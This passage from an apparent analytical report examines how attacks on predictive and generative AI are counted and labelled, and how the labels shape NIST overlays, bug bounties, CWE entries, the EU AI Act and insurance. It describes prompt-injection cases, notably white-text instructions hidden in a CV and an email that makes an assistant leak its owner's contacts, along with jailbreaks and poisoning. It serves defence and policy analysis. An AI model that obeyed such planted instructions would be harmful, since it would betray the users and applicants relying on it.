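Even perfectly labelled records describe only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The number in a dataset, n, is roughly

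$$n = N \times d \times r \times s$$

where N is the number of real incidents, d is the share that somebody notices, r is the share of those that somebody reports, and s is the share of reports that the researchers' search includes. Suppose criminals get 1,000 payments past fraud detectors and carry out 100 deepfake scams. If 1% of the payments and half of the scams end up in a dataset, it will contain 10 payments and 50 scams, and deepfakes will look five times as common.

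In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a study of 499 incidents, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) suspect that deepfake impersonations are over-reported because they are sensational and easy to understand. They add that failures of safety guardrails may be under-reported because companies have little incentive to publish problems they find in testing, and that people may hide their unauthorised use of AI at work.

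They attributed 198 incidents to malicious use, but only 19 to a lack of robustness against adversarial prompting. Jailbreaks may be undercounted because they can leave no victim to complain, while a deepfake of a politician works only if people see it. The 198 incidents are 40% of the total, compared with 61% for misuse in Huwyler's study, but the categories and selection rules differ, so the gap isn't evidence that malicious use has increased.

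#### Attacks on predictive models

Reporting bias is total when a search excludes a whole type of system. If researchers filter a vulnerability database for LLMs, s is zero for attacks on fraud detectors, spam filters and other predictive models that don't use an LLM. The search will return none of these attacks, however many there were.

Lambros and Wilson searched more broadly, using terms related to AI, so their dataset includes some incidents involving other kinds of model. But none of the 20 entries covers ordinary evasion of a fraud detector, so the correct label for such an attack would be "out of scope". Their examples of out-of-scope cases are mostly harms without an attacker, such as biased hiring tools. Their results therefore can't show whether attackers have moved from predictive to generative systems.

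Vulnerability databases would be a poor source for this question even if no entries were filtered out. They mostly record flaws in particular software products, which a developer can identify and fix. A spammer who rewords an advertisement to get past a spam filter doesn't need such a flaw, and the filter's owner would have no obvious reason to file a vulnerability report.

#### One incident or many

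The count also depends on what a database treats as one incident. The 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's face checks could reasonably be recorded as one entry or 80,000. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeated failures as an open problem.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database contained 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Counting reports instead of incidents would therefore give extra weight to the incidents journalists covered most. The database's taxonomy fields are optional, and contributors fill them in inconsistently. Sidhu and colleagues add that none of the taxonomies it hosts has labels for the full database. A chart of its labelled incidents therefore partly reflects which incidents people chose to label.

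### Testing a scheme before adopting it

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes a useful procedure, although its 156 incidents were service failures rather than attacks. Two people labelled about a fifth of them using a draft rulebook, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then divided up the incidents. A second round of labelling on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00).

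A team choosing a scheme for attacks on AI systems could adapt this procedure:

1. Decide what the labels are for and what counts as one case, such as a single attempt or a whole campaign.
2. Collect about 120 past cases. Include rare attacks, accidents, cases with missing evidence, and every type of system the team is responsible for.
3. Ask two people who will use the scheme to label 20 of the cases separately, with only the published definitions to guide them. Discuss the disagreements and write a rule for each kind. For example, a rule might say that hidden instructions in a CV count as indirect prompt injection even if the system only produces a score.
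4. Have both people label the other 100 cases without discussing them. Let them answer "no class fits" or "not enough evidence", and save their answers before anyone compares them.
5. Calculate coverage, the share of cases in the largest category, raw agreement, and kappa with its interval. Do this separately for each field, such as function and mechanism. With more than two labellers, use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure described in *CTI-HAL* (2025).
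6. List the pairs of classes that people confused most often. Merge them if the difference doesn't affect any decision, or write a clearer rule if it does. Test the new rule on cases that nobody used to write it.
7. Ask a third person to settle the remaining disagreements, without seeing any labels from an LLM. The result is an answer key. If the team wants an LLM to do the labelling, measure its precision and recall for each class against this key.

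The team should decide before the test how much agreement it needs. A much lower kappa is acceptable for a designer's checklist than for statistics that determine a budget. The team should also repeat the test when it adopts a new edition of the taxonomy, at least for classes whose definitions have changed.

At ten minutes per case, two people would need about 40 hours in total to label all 120 cases. A team that can't spare the time could label 30 in about ten hours. The smaller sample would probably reveal the worst confusions, though the kappa would be too uncertain to rely on.

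## What the label decides: defences, disclosure and law

How analysts label the CV with the white text can affect what other people do about it. An engineer who reads "evasion" may test how small changes to a CV affect its score, while one who reads "indirect prompt injection" may stop the software from extracting text that recruiters can't see. The label can also affect whether a company pays for a report of the flaw and whether an insurer covers the loss. It matters less in European law, where the main duties depend on what people use a system for.

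### NIST's control overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security measures, called controls. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI, with separate use cases for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of September 2026 required federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) project therefore became COSIS on 20 October. NIST did not change its older documents, so a search for the overlays should include both names.

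The work is also behind schedule. In a January annotated outline of the predictive overlay, NIST (2026) planned to issue a full draft by the middle of 2026 and finish the series in 2027. At the start of December 2026, the outline was still the only overlay text on the project page. The generative overlay is planned next and the agent overlay last.

NIST builds the overlays by matching the attack classes in its taxonomy to controls, and each control in the outline lists the identifiers of the attacks it addresses. The classification therefore determines which defences an organisation finds. None of the outline's eleven worked examples lists prompt injection, which is reasonable for an overlay about predictive AI. But one of the outline's two use cases is software that screens job applications, and if that software uses an LLM, instructions hidden in a CV as white text are an obvious threat.

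The closest worked example is a control for detecting unauthorised commands, which NIST links to model poisoning. NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as people check for SQL injection. This check would probably miss a polite request for a top score, because the request isn't a system command. Some of the other links also look provisional. The outline ties monitoring for denial of service to model extraction, for instance, although energy-latency attacks seem a closer match.

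#### One control in two overlays

Least privilege, control AC-06, means giving people and programs only the access they need. No overlay for generative AI exists to compare with the outline for predictive AI, but *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) lists example controls for one attack on generative AI.

| | Predictive outline, January 2026 | Generative example, September 2025 |
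|---|---|---|
| Attacks linked to AC-06 | Model poisoning (NISTAML.011) and data poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Model poisoning |
| Guidance | Limit the access of users, services, models and training pipelines, and consider giving each pipeline or service its own identity | None beyond the control's name |
| Status | Discussion draft | "Notional" example in slides |

The defence against model poisoning hardly changes whether the target is labelled predictive or generative. In both columns, the control protects a model from people who might tamper with it. Nine of the eleven controls in the generative example also appear somewhere in the predictive outline. This fits Pillitteri and Vassilev's view that AI systems will mostly need the same controls as other software.

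Least privilege (AC-06) should matter more for prompt injection, where it has to limit the model's own access as well as users' access to the model. NIST will presumably link AC-06 to indirect prompt injection in the generative overlay, but it has not published that text.

An attack left out of the taxonomy can also be left out of the defences. The slides list 13 threats to generative AI, which match the 13 classes in the generative half of NIST's index. Neither list includes fine-tuning circumvention.

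#### A system that belongs to both

NIST does not require organisations to use the overlays. It says that an organisation with several types of AI can use several overlays together, each with its own set of controls, but it doesn't discuss a single system that belongs to two types.

The practical choice is to apply both overlays to the LLM that screens CVs, just as the analyst records both function and mechanism. The predictive overlay covers the model's scores and any retraining on past hiring decisions, and the generative overlay will cover its response to instructions. If both include AC-06, the employer can implement it once and check it against both texts. Until the generative overlay exists, the employer can remove hidden text before the model reads a CV and limit the model's access to the CV and the job description.

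An employer could also make the opposite mistake and treat a logistic regression screener as generative. It may then pay for a filter that looks for hostile prompts while leaving the retraining data open to poisoning. Neither overlay is enough on its own, because NIST assumes the organisation already has the standard NIST controls for a moderate-impact system.

### Reporting a flaw to the vendor

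Many software companies publish rules for outsiders who want to report security flaws, and some pay for valid reports through a bug bounty. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for such policies from 264 AI vendors on bounty platforms, through search engines and on the vendors' websites. They chose the vendors from product lists by the market research company Gartner. They found that 96 vendors (36%) had no reporting channel and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

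The researchers extracted 140 mentions of a type of AI flaw from those 48 policies and recorded whether the vendor accepted or excluded each one. They sorted the types into flaws in AI systems, flaws in models and problems with generative features. Two researchers labelled the same 100 passages and agreed well (kappa 0.82). To compare the policies with academic research, they also drew up a six-category scheme from published surveys and taxonomies and used it to sort papers from four security conferences.

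These are some of the results for the policies:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Vendors accept flaws that violate a familiar security property, such as those that let one customer read another's data, but often exclude flaws that only make a model produce forbidden or false text. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

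A vendor that excludes jailbreaks from a bounty may still address them in other ways. Google has a separate programme for abuse, and Anthropic expanded its bounty to cover attacks on its models' safeguards. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct reports about AI problems to another channel, such as an online form, but pay nothing for them.

The wording of a report can therefore matter as much as the flaw. Suppose a researcher finds that a stranger's email can make an assistant send out its owner's address book. If she calls this a "jailbreak", a term some taxonomies define more broadly than others, a vendor may reject the report after reading the title. She would do better to call it "unauthorised access to a customer's contacts through indirect prompt injection" and to show that the victim is someone other than the attacker.

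The label can also change how much a bounty programme pays for a flaw. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

Someone who evades a predictive model may have more trouble finding somewhere to report it. Only five of the 140 mentions concern adversarial examples, and 68% of the vendors of data science and machine learning platforms had no reporting channel. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added OWASP's language model risks to their reporting categories, but OWASP's list has no entry for evading a fraud detector.

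The study covers only companies that sell AI products, so it leaves out organisations that build their own, such as a bank with an in-house fraud detector. It also covers only written policies, which can differ from practice. The company behind the coding tool Cursor, for example, has fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy doesn't mention AI.

Excluding harmful output also leaves a large gap between the problems vendors accept reports of and those the public hears about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents involving these vendors, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of them. Much of that gap is reasonable, because bounties are designed for flaws that an engineer can reproduce and fix, but it means harmful output needs its own reporting channel.

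### Two entries for two kinds of weakness

Once a vendor has confirmed a flaw in a product, the flaw may receive a public CVE number that identifies it. The CVE record can also name the underlying type of weakness from MITRE's CWE catalogue, which has different entries for the typical weaknesses of predictive and generative systems.

The entry for recognition systems is CWE-1039, MITRE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*. It applies when a product uses a method such as machine learning to recognise complex data, such as images or sounds, and fails to deal with inputs altered to cause a wrong answer. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* records one example, a flaw that let an attacker at the computer fool Windows Hello, Microsoft's face or fingerprint login system.

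MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that an LLM can't distinguish the data from the developer's instructions. MITRE classifies it as a kind of command injection. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists an example in GitLab, a software development platform, where an attacker could use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue.

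An engineer would start with the recognition model if a record is labelled CWE-1039, and with how the software builds its prompts if it is labelled CWE-1427. CWE-1427 is therefore more useful for the CV with the hidden instruction, even though the system produces only a score.

MITRE's description of CWE-1427 includes outside sources such as web pages, but MITRE warns in its usage notes that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may have a different root cause and need a different entry. In the email assistant's case, CWE-1427 fits if the developer mixed the stranger's message with trusted instructions. If the main mistake was letting the assistant send private data to strangers, an access control weakness may fit better.

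MITRE also rates cleaning up untrusted input as highly effective against this weakness. That is plausible for its example, a program that expects two CWE numbers and can reject anything else, but much less so for an email assistant, because hostile instructions can consist of ordinary words.

So far, few records use either entry. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, and a smaller tracker, cve.yack.one, lists three under CWE-1039. These totals are weak evidence of how often people attack each kind of system.

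Even these small totals may contain mistakes. In November 2026, vuln.today listed a flaw in building-control software under CWE-1427, although the flaw involved tricking a program into loading the wrong file and had no apparent connection with an LLM. That kind of flaw belongs under CWE-427, so somebody may have typed an extra digit. The category has fewer than 20 records, so one such error noticeably changes the total.

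### The EU AI Act's list of attacks

The EU AI Act puts its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The requirements apply to both predictive and generative systems, so a CV screener is normally high-risk whether it uses logistic regression or an LLM. A spam filter normally isn't high-risk, and the Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring.

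#### What the text requires

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It then names problems that the technical measures must address "where appropriate". The first column of this table paraphrases the Act, and the other two are an interpretation:

| Problem named in Article 15(5) | Closest part of NIST's taxonomy | Main difference |
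|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of the training data set (data poisoning) | Data, targeted and backdoor poisoning | Little |
| Manipulation of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning) | Model poisoning | NIST's class also includes hostile updates in federated learning |
| Inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake (adversarial examples or model evasion) | Evasion | Little |
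| Confidentiality attacks | Privacy compromises | The Act doesn't define the term |
| Model flaws | None | A flaw is not an attack |

This vocabulary comes from research on predictive models, and the list doesn't mention prompt injection or jailbreaks.

#### Whether prompt injection is covered

The CV is the strongest case for including prompt injection. Its hidden instruction is an input designed to make the model give a wrong score, so it fits the Act's description of evasion, even though an analyst would record the mechanism as indirect prompt injection.

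The Act's listed terms fit less well when a prompt injection makes an assistant reveal private files, and its wording doesn't settle whether they apply. One could argue that the model made a mistake by obeying, or that the leak was a confidentiality attack. An opposing lawyer could reply that the model correctly followed the instructions in the text, and that "confidentiality attacks" means attacks that extract the model or its training data.

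This dispute may have little practical effect, because the opening duty in Article 15(5) is broader than the list. A stranger who plants an instruction in a document is a third party trying to alter the system's output. The words "shall include" also suggest that the list isn't exhaustive. So the better interpretation is that a provider of a high-risk system has to deal with indirect prompt injection, whether or not it counts as evasion.

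Jailbreaks are harder to fit in because the attacker is usually an authorised user. If a recruiter gets a screening system to ignore a restriction, it isn't obvious that he is an "unauthorised third party", or that the model has made a mistake when it produces what he asked for.

#### Duties on general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include many LLMs. All these providers must meet documentation and copyright requirements, among others, with some exceptions for open-source models. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has the high-impact capabilities that qualify it for this category.

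Unlike Article 15(5), Article 55 doesn't list attacks. However, recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, includes "circumvention of safety measures" among the things cybersecurity protection should consider, which describes a jailbreak fairly well. A recital can guide interpretation but doesn't create a duty by itself.

If a company builds a CV screener on someone else's LLM, both sets of rules can apply. The company has to meet Article 15, and the LLM's developer has to meet the rules for general-purpose models. The company can't assume that the developer's adversarial testing covered white text in CVs.

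The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the CV screener, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

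### Insurance

Insurers sort the same attacks by which policy might pay for the loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats, many of them from OWASP's lists and ATLAS, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently gave each of the 1,430 combinations one of four codes: covered, silent, excluded, or no public position. "Silent" means the policy neither clearly covers the threat nor excludes it. For example, a cyber policy may cover "unauthorized access to a Computer System" without making clear whether prompt injection counts.

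Leung and colleagues relied largely on insurers' public descriptions of their products, so their codes show what insurers claim to cover rather than what they would pay. They also found that some distinctions in security taxonomies matter little for insurance. For example, direct and indirect prompt injection almost always receive the same coverage.

The distinction between predictive and generative AI can matter a great deal in insurance, though. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has published an exclusion for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". The exclusion probably wouldn't apply to a CV screener that uses logistic regression. If the screener used an LLM that outputs only a number, the employer could argue that the system is predictive because of how it is used, and the insurer could argue that it is generative because it contains an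 LLM.
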